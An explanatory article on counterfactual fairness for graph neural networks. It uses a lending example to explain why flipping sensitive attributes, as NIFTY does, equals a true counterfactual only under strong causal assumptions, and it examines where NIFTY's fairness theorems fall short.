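# Counterfactual Fairness by Flipping Sensitive Attributes in Graph Data: Assumptions and Failures

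## What is counterfactual fairness, and what does a graph add to it?

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging a machine-learning model's predictions about people. A prediction about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group, with everything that follows from group membership changed too. A recorded characteristic that should not unfairly affect a prediction, such as race, gender or age group, is called a *sensitive attribute*. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed the criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) for tables of data in which each row describes one person and the rows are unrelated. Other researchers have since extended it to graphs, which record people and the connections between them.

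One example is a lender who scores loan applicants partly by who their contacts are. Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) wrote of a "growing practice of using social network data in credit scoring", and *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) describes a model that links applicants, accounts and credit-bureau records to predict defaults.

### A lender with a network

In the lender's graph, each applicant is a *node*, and a connection between two applicants is an *edge*. Whoever builds the graph decides what an edge represents, such as a friendship or a past payment. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduces the German credit graph, a test dataset built from the records of 1,000 bank clients. In that graph, an edge joins two clients with similar credit accounts. Every node also has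 *features*, the numbers on file for that person, which usually include the sensitive attribute. Past clients have a known *label*, which here is whether they repaid. *Node classification* means predicting the label for nodes that lack one.

An ordinary credit model would score an applicant from that applicant's own features. A *graph neural network* (GNN) also uses the features of the neighbours, meaning the nodes at the other end of each edge. One layer of such a network, in the form that Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, made popular, does the following for each node v:

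hᵥ(new) = σ( W₁ · hᵥ + W₂ · average of hᵤ over the neighbours u of v )

Here hᵥ is the list of numbers that the model currently holds for node v, which at the start is just the person's features. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that training adjusts, one for the node's own numbers and one for the neighbours' average. The function σ is a simple nonlinear step, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. (Some GNNs add up the neighbours instead of averaging them; nothing below depends on this.)

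Suppose an applicant, Vera, has a single feature X, a savings score of 5, and two contacts, Omar with a score of 7 and Lucia with a score of 3. Vera's own score and her neighbours' average each have a weight of one half. The neighbours' average is 5, so Vera's new number is ½ · 5 + ½ · 5 = 5. A second layer repeats the operation on the new numbers. Because Omar's new number depends partly on his own contacts, Vera's result then depends on people two steps away. Hamilton and colleagues used two layers and sampled 25 neighbours at one step and 10 at the other, so a single prediction could draw on up to 250 people two steps away. The list of numbers from the last layer is the node's *representation*, written z, and a final classifier turns z into a predicted label ŷ.

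### Computing what would have been different

We need a model of what group membership affects to work out what Vera's file would have looked like if she had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues use a *structural causal model*, an approach they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a set of equations describing how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved noise. We can draw it as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The nodes in this graph are variables, such as income, rather than people as in the lender's graph. A *descendant* of the sensitive attribute is any variable that the attribute causes, directly or through other variables.

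The smallest useful model has one equation:

X = 2S + U

S is the sensitive attribute, which is either 0 or 1, and X is the savings score. U is everything else that affects the score, and is assumed to be independent of S. Being in group 1 adds two points to the score, perhaps because members of that group get better-paid jobs.

Vera belongs to group 1 (S = 1) and has a savings score of X = 5. Pearl's procedure finds her counterfactual in three steps. *Abduction* infers the noise from her recorded data, which gives U = 5 − 2 = 3. *Action* sets her attribute to S = 0 and keeps U at 3, since U is whatever about Vera does not come from her group. *Prediction* runs the equation again and gives X = 2 · 0 + 3 = 3, the savings score Vera would have had in group 0. The record S = 0, X = 3 is her *true counterfactual*, the data that the stated causal model implies when every effect of changing S is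 included.

A *flip* does only the middle step. It changes the recorded attribute and leaves all other features and all connections as they were, which gives S = 0, X = 5. Under the same equation, a person in group 0 with a score of 5 must have U = 5. The flipped record therefore describes a different person, with a higher U than Vera. The flip would match the true counterfactual if S had no effect on X, but *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) calls that assumption unrealistic in its discussion of NIFTY, the flip-based training method of Agarwal and colleagues.

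Other worked examples use the same arithmetic. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, use an example modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. They assume that income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U, with N = 1 for locals and N = 0 for immigrants. Bob, a local with an income of 0.9, has U = 0.2, so as an immigrant he would have had an income of 0.7. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, start from a 27-year-old man who earns 65,000 and has a 60 per cent chance of getting a loan. They reject changing "m" to "f" while keeping the 65,000, because gender affects job opportunities and his female counterpart would probably not have earned the same.

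This result depends on the assumed equation and causal diagram. Different coefficients would have given Vera a different counterfactual, and a diagram without the arrow from S to X would have left her score at 5. Checking every possible diagram is impractical, since Valério and colleagues note that ten variables already allow about 4.2 · 10¹⁸ of them. In richer models, more than one value of U may fit the same file. In that case, abduction yields a probability distribution over U, and the counterfactual is a distribution as well.

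### The 2017 definition

With this machinery Kusner and colleagues could state their criterion exactly. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute s,

P( Ŷ(S←s) = y | X = x, S = s ) = P( Ŷ(S←s′) = y | X = x, S = s )

for every possible prediction y and every other value s′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ(S←s′) means the prediction that the model would make on the person's counterfactual data, after all three steps. What stands to the right of the bar is the same on both sides, namely the person's actual file. The comparison is thus between Vera and Vera, and not between Vera and some average member of group 0.

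Two lending rules illustrate the definition. Under the first, the lender approves anyone whose X is at least 4. Under the second, the lender subtracts two points from X for members of group 1 and then applies the same threshold.

| Rule | Vera's file (S = 1, X = 5) | True counterfactual (S = 0, X = 3) | Flip (S = 0, X = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if X ≥ 4 | approve | refuse | approve |
| Approve if X − 2S ≥ 4 | refuse | refuse | approve |

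The first rule does not use the sensitive attribute, but it is still unfair by the definition because Vera gets the loan and would not have got it in the other group. The second rule uses the attribute and is fair, because X − 2S equals U, which does not change. A test that flips S but leaves X unchanged would wrongly judge the first rule fair and the second unfair.

Kusner and colleagues use a car insurance example to show that leaving out the sensitive attribute can make predictions unfair. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and to have more accidents. Members of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. An insurer who prices by colour and ignores race will overcharge members of that race. In a linear version of the example, an insurer who includes both race and colour in the regression predicts from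 aggressiveness alone, as intended.

A predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of the attribute, because those variables keep the same values (or the same distribution) when the attribute changes. U is one such variable, so a predictor can use it if U can be inferred. A predictor can also use a descendant whose dependence on the attribute cancels out, as in X − 2S, but this cancellation is not guaranteed in general.

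### Gaps between groups

Most measurements of fairness do without any of this. They compare how often a model gives the good outcome to each group. The *statistical parity gap*, also known as the demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups in their rates of positive predictions:

ΔSP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

The *equal opportunity gap* is the same difference, counted only among people whose true label y is positive, which for the lender means people who would in fact repay:

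ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

The best value for both is zero. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants in each group and approves 60 in group 1 and 45 in group 0. Then ΔSP is 0.15. Suppose also that 80 applicants in group 1 would repay and the lender approves 56 of them, while 60 in group 0 would repay and it approves 42 of them. Both of these approval rates are 70 per cent, so ΔEO is zero. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the same two formulas for node classification, and researchers who work on graphs routinely report both. They are convenient because anybody with the predictions, the attribute and (for ΔEO) the true labels can compute them without a causal model.

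That convenience has a drawback, which is easiest to see with a lender who predicts perfectly. Such a lender approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, so ΔEO is zero. But Kusner and colleagues ask why people default. In their example, whether someone has a job depends on their qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced. A qualified person whom a prejudiced employer turned away may default for lack of a salary, but would have repaid as a member of the other group. The lender's correct prediction for that person therefore depends on group membership and is not counterfactually fair. Although the default is real, Kusner and colleagues treat it as the result of people being punished for something outside their control, and would have the lender base predictions on factors that group membership did not cause.

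Counterfactual fairness does not guarantee statistical parity, although some researchers have claimed that the two are equivalent. In the one-equation model above, a score computed from U alone has the same distribution in both groups, so counterfactual fairness does imply parity there. But Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that this comes from the simplicity of the diagram. A predictor may also use variables that precede the attribute. If those differ between the groups, the predictor can be counterfactually fair and still approve one group more often.

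Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Imagine that every person has two savings scores, one for each group they might have belonged to, and that the data show only the one for their actual group. Let both scores follow bell curves. The lender now rates applicants by how far they stand above or below their own group's average, measured in units of that group's spread. These ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. If the same U determines both of a person's scores, as the equation X = 2S + U assumes, Vera would have received the same rating in group 0. If each group has its own independent noise, her rating in group 0 would have been unrelated to her actual one. Silva argues that nobody can use data to distinguish these two cases, even data from an experiment, because no one is ever observed in both groups.

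Counterfactual fairness concerns what would have happened to a particular person if their sensitive attribute had been different. Gaps between groups can be measured, but they don't determine this. Counterfactual fairness also depends on assumptions that no data can fully check. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) measures both kinds of fairness in image classifiers and reports that counterfactually fair classifiers do not always satisfy group fairness.

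### What the connections change

The examples in the 2017 paper all consider one person at a time. Once the lender uses a GNN, the prediction for Vera also depends on Omar and Lucia, including their sensitive attributes.

Omar belongs to group 1 and has a score of 7, so his U is 5. If he had belonged to group 0, his score would have been 5. The average over Vera's two contacts would then have been 4 instead of 5, and her own number after one layer would have been ½ · 5 + ½ · 4 = 4.5. If the lender's cut-off is 4.8, Vera would lose the loan because of Omar's group, although nothing about her has changed. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) raise this concern in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, writing that it would be a serious ethical issue if the race of an applicant's close contacts affected a bank's decision.

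The attribute can also affect who the contacts are. Perhaps Vera and Omar met through an association that only members of group 1 join. If Omar had belonged to group 0, there would have been no edge between them, Lucia would have been Vera's only contact, and Vera's number would have been ½ · 5 + ½ · 3 = 4. Ma and colleagues give the example of race, which can influence both a person's social relations and their neighbourhood. The attribute can also affect edges that record similarity. If the lender connects applicants with similar accounts, an attribute that changes the accounts may also change the edges.

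Ma and colleagues therefore widened the definition. Write X for everyone's features and A for the *adjacency matrix*, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. A model satisfies *graph counterfactual fairness* if, for every node i,

P( zᵢ(S←s′) | X, A ) = P( zᵢ(S←s″) | X, A )

where s′ and s″ are now complete lists of attribute values, one value for each person in the graph, and the counterfactual recomputes features and edges alike. For Vera, Omar and Lucia there are eight such lists. For the 1,000 clients of the German credit graph there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so any practical method can try only a few of them. The requirement is on the representation zᵢ and not on the final label, but a classifier that sees only zᵢ will inherit the property.

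How much the contacts matter depends on who tends to know whom. *Homophily* is the tendency of nodes with the same attribute value to be connected more often than expected by chance. The comparison with chance is needed because groups differ in size. If 80 per cent of applicants belong to group 1 and friendships form at random, about 80 per cent of the friends of group 1 members will also be in group 1, which is not homophily in this sense. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, a review of research on social networks, call the similarity expected by chance baseline homophily and any excess over it inbreeding homophily. They find that race and ethnicity are the strongest divide in American networks, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. In one study of schools that they cite, third-graders had about two thirds as many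 cross-race friendships as expected by chance, and by middle school this had fallen to a tenth.

When a graph is homophilous, a GNN averages each node mostly with members of its own group. Dong and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy graph whose features start out evenly spread and whose edges mostly run within groups. After the averaging step, the representations of the two groups are farther apart.

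Homophily alone, however, does not show that the attribute affected who formed ties. McPherson and colleagues count ties as inbreeding homophily whether they come from personal preference, from the schools and workplaces where people meet, or from another trait that correlates with the attribute. In the last case, the attribute might have caused none of the ties, and Vera might have had the same friends in either group. The lender can easily calculate the share of same-group edges in its graph, but cannot tell from it which edges would exist if Vera's or Omar's group were different.

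## How does training on flipped attributes work?

Flip-based training gives a model two versions of each person's record, the original and one with the sensitive attribute flipped, and pushes it towards the same output on both. Making the flipped version doesn't require a causal model, because only the recorded attribute changes. Researchers applied the idea to text before graphs, by swapping words.

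### Two uses for an altered copy

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) studied classifiers that detect toxic comments on internet forums. One such classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance. Words like "gay" had appeared unusually often in the toxic comments of the training data. Garg and colleagues made copies of comments that differed from the originals only in one identity word, and compared two ways of using these copies.

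*Counterfactual augmentation* adds the copy to the training data with the original comment's label, and the model learns from it as from any other example. *Counterfactual logit pairing* instead adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

loss = Σ J( f(x), y ) + λ · Σ | g(x) − g(x′) |

J measures the error of the prediction f(x) against the label y. The copy of x is x′, and g is the model's raw score before conversion into a probability. The weight λ sets how much a difference between g(x) and g(x′) adds to the loss. Garg and colleagues drew one random copy per comment to limit computation.

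Suppose a model gives a toxic comment a 0.98 probability of being toxic and gives its flipped copy 0.80. Under augmentation, both predictions are correct and their log losses are small, about 0.02 and 0.22, so training does little to bring them together. The raw scores are 3.9 and 1.4, a difference of 2.5, so the penalty adds 2.5λ to the loss regardless of how accurate the two predictions are.

Garg and colleagues trained with 35 identity words and held back others for testing. The table gives the average difference in predicted toxicity between non-toxic comments and their altered copies.

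| Training | Real comments, training words | Synthetic sentences, training words | Real comments, held-out words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 |

Augmentation barely helped on real comments and made results worse on synthetic sentences. The penalty nearly eliminated the gap for words swapped during training but did little for other words. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the methods.

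Augmentation also has to label the flipped copy, and the original's label may be wrong for it. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". In lending, the applicant whom a prejudiced employer turned away would have repaid in the other group, but augmentation would still label their flipped file "default". The penalty needs no label for the copy, but it still pushes the model toward equal outputs where different ones might be right. With λ = 5, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected model had caught, and Garg and colleagues judged that 27 of these had copies that should have received a different answer.

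### NIFTY step by step

Agarwal and colleagues applied the penalty approach to graphs. Their method, NIFTY, is named for "unifying fairness and stability", where stability means that small random errors in the data should not change a representation much. Its Definition 1 calls an encoder counterfactually fair if, for every node u,

ENC(u) = ENC(ũˢ)

The encoder, ENC, is the part of the GNN that computes a node's representation. The node ũˢ is u with its sensitive attribute flipped, not u's true counterfactual.

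During training, NIFTY uses three versions of the graph: the original, a flipped copy and a noisy copy. In the noisy copy, each non-sensitive feature has a 10 per cent chance of receiving random noise, and each edge has a 0.1 per cent chance of being removed. In the German credit graph, which has 26 non-sensitive features per client and 22,242 edges, this alters two or three features of a typical client and removes about 22 edges.

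The same encoder, with the same weights, processes all three versions. In the experiments it has a single layer and produces 16 numbers per node. NIFTY then measures how far apart two representations are by their *cosine distance*, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The representations (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a cosine of 24/25 and a distance of 0.04. The penalty for each node is

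Lₛ = ½ · [ D( t(z), sg(z̃) ) + D( t(z̃), sg(z) ) ]

averaged over the nodes. Here z is the original representation, z̃ is the representation of an altered copy, D is the cosine distance, and t is one extra layer that learns to map one representation onto the other.

The symbol sg stands for *stop-gradient*, which means that training treats one representation in each pair as a fixed target and adjusts the weights only through the other. An encoder could make every distance zero by giving all nodes the same representation, which would be useless to a lender. Agarwal and colleagues took the stop-gradient from research on learning image representations without labels, where it helps prevent this collapse.

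The full loss also includes the ordinary classification error L꜀:

L = (1 − λ) · L꜀ + λ · Lₛ

Setting λ = 0 leaves the copies out of NIFTY's loss, and setting λ = 1 leaves out the labels. Agarwal and colleagues set λ to 0.6, so a classification error of 0.5 and a distance of 0.04 give a loss of 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.04 = 0.224.

Even a penalty of zero would not guarantee Definition 1, because cosine distance ignores length. The representations (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a distance of zero because they point the same way, but a classifier that approves anyone whose two numbers add up to more than 10 would refuse the first and approve the second. The extra layer t could also learn to compensate for the flip, so that t(z) matches z̃ even though z and z̃ differ. The noisy copy discourages this because its attribute is unchanged, so t has no flip to compensate for.

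NIFTY also changes the network. In the layer formula of the previous section, W₁ holds the weights for a node's own numbers and W₂ holds the weights for its neighbours' numbers. Of these two, NIFTY normalises only W₁, dividing it by its *largest singular value*, the greatest factor by which the matrix can increase the length of a vector (a list of numbers). For example, if W₁ triples the first of two numbers and halves the second, its largest singular value is 3. After division by 3, W₁ leaves the first number unchanged and divides the second by 6.

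One round of training goes as follows:

1. Divide W₁ in every layer by its largest singular value.
2. Make a noisy copy and a flipped copy of every node.
3. Run the same encoder on the original and on both copies.
4. Pass the representations through t and compute Lₛ.
5. Classify the training nodes from their original representations and compute L꜀.
6. Adjust the weights of the encoder, t and the classifier to reduce L.

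Agarwal and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds. After training, the lender can discard the copies and t and predict from the real graph alone. The sensitive attribute stays among the features, but the model has learned to respond less to it.

### Many values and many people

Agarwal and colleagues consider only attributes with two values, where a flip has one possible result. If an attribute has k values, each node has k − 1 altered versions, and the natural extension is to average the penalty over all of them, which takes more computation as k grows. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic bank dataset of 515,088 accounts and treats country, which has 34 values, as the sensitive attribute. Training on every alternative would require 33 altered versions of each account, or about 17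 million in all.

One remedy is to draw a random alternative each time, as Garg and colleagues did with identity words. Another is to reuse computation across versions. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) does this for tabular data with no links between people, by feeding all categories of the sensitive attribute through the network in a single pass. Most of the computation involves the other features, which are the same in every version. Compared with processing separate altered copies, this cut the average time per training round from 53 to 14 seconds on a regression task, but only from 21.5 to 19.5 seconds on classification.

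The amount of computation grows much faster under graph counterfactual fairness, because n people have 2ⁿ joint settings. A computer that checked a billion settings a second could check every setting for 40 people in about 18 minutes, but would need more than 36 years for 60 people.

There are too many settings to try even among immediate neighbours. An average client in the German credit graph has about 44 neighbours, which gives 2⁴⁵ settings including the client's own value. Trying them all would take almost ten hours per client at the same speed. Ma and colleagues cut each node's surroundings down to 20 nodes, including the node itself. The other 19 nodes still have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 settings, of which they sample two. To measure fairness afterwards, they try settings in which none, half or all of the nodes in the graph have the value 1. These samples can expose a violation, but they cannot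 show that the model is fair under every setting.

### One node or every node

Definition 1 describes a single flip, in which u's attribute changes and its neighbours keep theirs. NIFTY's training procedure, however, uses a global flip, which Ma and colleagues describe as flipping the attributes of all nodes and keeping everything else the same. Valdivia, Barros and colleagues describe it the same way in *FairGNN-Bagging*. The global flip takes much less computation, because one altered copy of the German credit graph serves all 1,000 clients, whereas single flips would require 1,000 copies with one change in each.

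The two kinds of flip impose different conditions on the encoder. Suppose Vera, Omar and Lucia all belong to group 1, and the part of Vera's representation that comes from the sensitive attribute equals w₁ times her own value plus w₂ times her contacts' average.

| Attributes | Vera's number | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | w₁ + w₂ | – |
| Vera flipped | w₂ | w₁ |
| All three flipped | 0 | w₁ + w₂ |

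If w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, Vera's own attribute has no effect and Definition 1 holds for her, but a global flip still changes her number. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, a global flip leaves her number unchanged, but flipping only her attribute changes it. An encoder that has learned to ignore global flips therefore may not satisfy the definition that NIFTY starts from.

Multerer and colleagues use an intermediate version to audit models that are already trained. They copy the whole transaction graph and reset every account from one country to another, with the United States as the reference. They acknowledge that this tests the effect of changing the origin of a transaction and all others from the same country, rather than of that transaction alone. A few predictions changed even for American accounts, whose country had stayed the same, because the reset shifted the distribution of features in the graph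 and the software rescaled all inputs to match.

### What the theorems guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for NIFTY's fairness. Their Theorem 2 states that flipping a node's attribute changes its representation by at most the product of the sizes of the W₁ matrices:

‖ ENC(ũˢ) − ENC(u) ‖ ≤ ‖W₁⁽¹⁾‖ · ‖W₁⁽²⁾‖ · … · ‖W₁⁽ᴷ⁾‖

K is the number of layers, and the size of a matrix is its largest singular value. The proof goes layer by layer. The nonlinear step at the end of a layer cannot increase a difference, so the change in a node's output is no larger than

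‖ W₁ · (change in u's own numbers) + W₂ · (change in the sum over u's neighbours) ‖

Agarwal and colleagues then drop the neighbour term. They first do this in Theorem 1, which concerns random noise, because the probability of losing an edge is tiny. Theorem 2 reuses the argument. A flip changes one number in u's own features by 1, so only the matrix sizes remain.

The step is valid for a single flip and a one-layer encoder, because the neighbours' features have not changed. It fails with a second layer, because Omar's numbers depend on Vera's attribute after the first layer, and the second layer uses them to compute hers. The experiments use one layer, so this problem does not affect them.

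The global flip also changes every neighbour's attribute, however rarely edges are dropped. The layer in the proof adds up the neighbours instead of averaging them, so Vera's two contacts in group 1 contribute a change of up to 2‖W₂‖. For a client with 44 neighbours, all from one group, the maximum is 44‖W₂‖. If the neighbours come from different groups, their changes partly cancel out, since some attributes go from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. But NIFTY's normalisation doesn't limit W₂, so Theorem 2 gives no bound for the flip that the training uses.

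Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees little. After the normalisation, each W₁ has a size of exactly 1, so the product of their sizes, and therefore the bound, is also 1, while Definition 1 requires a change of 0. An encoder that outputs only Vera's sensitive attribute as her representation satisfies the theorem, because its W₁ has size 1 and a flip changes its output by 1, yet it is about as unfair as an encoder can be. Training cannot lower the bound by shrinking W₁, because the normalisation scales small matrices back up to size 1.

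The normalisation may still help in practice. In a test on the Recidivism graph of defendants released on bail, normalisation without the penalty lowered the share of predicted labels that changed under a flip from 9.0 to 2.6 per cent. The theorem does not explain this drop, since it allows a change of 1 either way.

Agarwal and colleagues add a proposition that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only counterfactually fair representations. This follows immediately from Definition 1, because equal representations lead to equal predictions. In their proof, however, they use a stronger condition for fairness, that the representation is statistically independent of the attribute. If Vera's representation were just her savings score, a flip would leave it unchanged, but the score would still carry information about her group. The proposition also applies only to representations that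 are already fair, and a bound of 1 does not establish that a representation is fair.

### Recent variants

Later methods keep the flip and change other parts of the procedure. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) adapts it to finding unusual nodes, such as fake accounts. The model is an autoencoder, which compresses each node's features into a representation and then reconstructs the features from it. Nodes that it reconstructs badly count as anomalies. The method flips every node's sensitive attribute, leaves the edges alone, and penalises differences between the reconstructions of the original and flipped graphs rather than between their representations. It also splits each representation into two halves and trains one half so that a second network cannot predict the sensitive attribute from it.

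Valdivia and colleagues leave NIFTY's loss unchanged and train 10 or 20 NIFTY models, each on a version of the graph with about 30 per cent of its edges randomly removed. The models then vote on each node's label. In one variant, only the 80 per cent of models with the best counterfactual fairness scores during training vote. Valdivia and colleagues also test a technique by Franco and colleagues (2024) that replaces same-group edges in the noisy copy with edges between groups until same-group edges make up no more than a chosen share. This changes who is connected to whom, but to meet a fixed target rather than to reflect what the attribute caused.

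*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual and Balance* (2025) again uses augmentation. One network generates nodes with a changed sensitive attribute, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This pushes the first network to adjust the other features until the generated nodes look plausible. The method also weights small groups more heavily in the loss. A generated node can look like a typical member of the other group without matching the data a particular person would have had if their sensitive attribute were different. It also keeps the original node's label, which may be wrong for the new node.

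## When is a flipped graph a true counterfactual?

Flipping the sensitive attribute performs only the action step of Pearl's procedure. The flipped graph is therefore the true counterfactual when the next step, prediction, would change nothing else. Determining whether it would requires a causal model.

### The no-descendants condition

Abduction fixes the noise at values that reproduce the real data. Rerunning the equations with a new attribute value can then change a variable only if its equation includes the attribute or another variable that has changed. This means only the attribute's descendants can change, and every other variable keeps its recorded value. A flip therefore equals the true counterfactual if the sensitive attribute has no descendants among the features and edges that the model takes as input.

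In a graph, this condition has to hold for the attribute of every person whose record changes, and for everyone's features and edges. Variables the lender doesn't record can still make it fail. For example, if group membership affects people's jobs and jobs affect savings, the savings score is a descendant of the attribute. The condition then fails even if the lender has no record of job titles and the attribute doesn't affect savings directly.

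A flipped record exactly matches the true counterfactual for everyone when the condition holds, and can still match it for some people when the condition fails. For example, if the lender caps savings scores at 10, an applicant with U = 12 has a score of 10 in either group, so a flip gives that applicant's true counterfactual. But a flip gives the wrong record for Vera, whose score would have fallen from 5 to 3.

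Checking the condition requires much less knowledge than computing a counterfactual. It requires knowing which variables the attribute affects, but not the equations that determine by how much. That knowledge can still be hard to get, since the true causal graph is rarely known in full, as *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* notes. When people do know part of the causal graph, they often know that the condition is false. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023), a survey, states the flip's assumption in nearly the terms used here and adds that it is "not valid in most situations".

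### Four assumptions and how they fail

The condition contains three assumptions about what the attribute does not affect. Methods that reuse the original label for the flipped copy make a fourth assumption, that the attribute does not affect the label.

The first condition is that the attribute has no effect on the person's own features. Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from an entrance exam (the LSAT) and earlier grades. They judged that race and sex had biased all three, so no observed feature was free of the attributes' influence. The effect of sex was small, however. In their fitted model, the weights of sex on earlier grades were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and on the LSAT they were 1.1 for both. Flipping sex in that dataset would therefore come close to the true counterfactual.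 Flipping race would not, since even a model without race as an input gave different predictions once the test score and grades had changed along with race.

The second assumption is that the attribute has no effect on connections. Agarwal and colleagues observe in their introduction that people with similar sensitive attributes tend to connect, and then define flipping a node's attribute as changing it "while keeping everything else constant". These statements are consistent, because homophily can arise without the attribute causing any tie. However, Agarwal and colleagues don't give the explanation this requires of where the homophily came from.

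Some graphs break the second assumption because of how they were built. In the Recidivism graph, which Ma and colleagues call Bail, edges join defendants with similar criminal records and demographics, and the sensitive attribute is race. If race is among those demographics, the rule for drawing edges uses the sensitive attribute directly. In the Credit defaulter graph, another standard test dataset, edges join people with similar spending and payment patterns, and the sensitive attribute is age. Even if the rule doesn't use age, age may affect the edges by affecting how people spend. In both graphs, someone could update the features and apply the original rule again, but a friendship network has no such rule.

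Third, the attribute must have no effect on other people's data. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, give the example of a borrower whose repayment depends partly on the experiences of friends and family. They write each person's features as

xᵢ = f( sᵢ, { sⱼ for everyone j within k steps of i }, uᵢ )

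so that other people's attributes enter the equation for person i directly. Suppose that applicants with more contacts in group 1 hear about better jobs, and that the savings score is now 2S + G + U, where G is the share of a person's contacts who belong to group 1. Vera has a score of 5, and both of her contacts, Omar and Lucia, are in group 1. Her U is therefore 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. If Omar had belonged to group 0, G would have been ½ and Vera's score 4.5. Flipping Omar's record leaves it at 5.

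In the earlier example of Omar and the cut-off, Omar's group affected Vera's prediction because the GNN averaged his score with hers. Here his group affects the data in her own file, so even a credit model that ignored the network would make a different prediction for Vera depending on Omar's group.

Interference also makes the equations harder to learn. Dai and colleagues point out that people with different surroundings in effect follow different causal mechanisms, so what an analyst learns from applicants with two contacts may not apply to applicants with forty. Their framework still takes the network as given, so it relaxes the third assumption but not the second.

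The fourth assumption, that the attribute has no effect on the label, matters for augmentation but not for NIFTY, which doesn't label its flipped copies. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from where people live, using arrest records as labels. Segregated housing makes a resident's neighbourhood depend on race, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests for the same behaviour. A resident with an arrest record might have had none as a member of the other group, because they would have lived somewhere with fewer police. In that case, a flipped copy that keeps the label "arrested" trains the model on a false label.

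A person's label can also depend on other people's attributes. In a synthetic graph that Ma and colleagues built for testing, each person's label depends partly on the average attribute value of that person and their neighbours. Flipping only Omar's attribute could then change the correct label for his neighbour Vera.

### Does it matter what causes the attribute?

Ma and colleagues also assume that the sensitive attribute is *exogenous*, meaning that nothing else in the causal model causes it. Unlike the other four assumptions, this one isn't needed for a flip to be a true counterfactual.

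A flip can be an exact counterfactual even when the attribute has causes, because the action step overrides the equation that normally produces the attribute. In Ceragioli and Primiero's example, gender affects marital status, since there are more widows than widowers. To ask what would have happened if a married man had been divorced, they erase the arrow from gender to marital status and leave his gender unchanged. Only the consequences of marital status need recomputing, so the flip is exact if none of them are among the model's inputs.

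The causes of a sensitive attribute matter when we estimate its effect from data. Suppose that a person's region of birth affects both their group and their savings, and that the lender did not record the region. Being in group 1 adds two points to the savings score, and regional differences put group 1 another point ahead, so the observed gap is three points. An analyst who assumes that the attribute is exogenous will attribute the whole gap to group membership and calculate Vera's counterfactual score as 5 − 3 = 2, when the correct score is 5 − 2 = 3.

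This is *confounding*, and it can also make the flip look worse than it is. If region of birth accounted for the entire gap and group membership for none of it, flipping Vera's attribute and leaving her score at 5 would be correct, and subtracting the gap to "repair" the copy would introduce an error. So a correlation between the attribute and a feature is not enough to show that the flip has failed.

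*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that unmeasured confounding can produce bias that causal fairness criteria do not account for. The thesis proposes computing the worst violation of counterfactual fairness that a given amount of confounding could cause. On graphs, a hidden cause may also affect both features and edges. For example, a shared home town might raise both two people's savings and their chance of being friends. Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2025) model such hidden causes in *Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs* and argue that earlier graph methods relied on oversimplified causal relationships.

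Selection into the dataset can have the same effect as confounding, even when the attribute is exogenous in the population. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes this argument, and one of its examples is the law-school data, which include only students already admitted to a law school.

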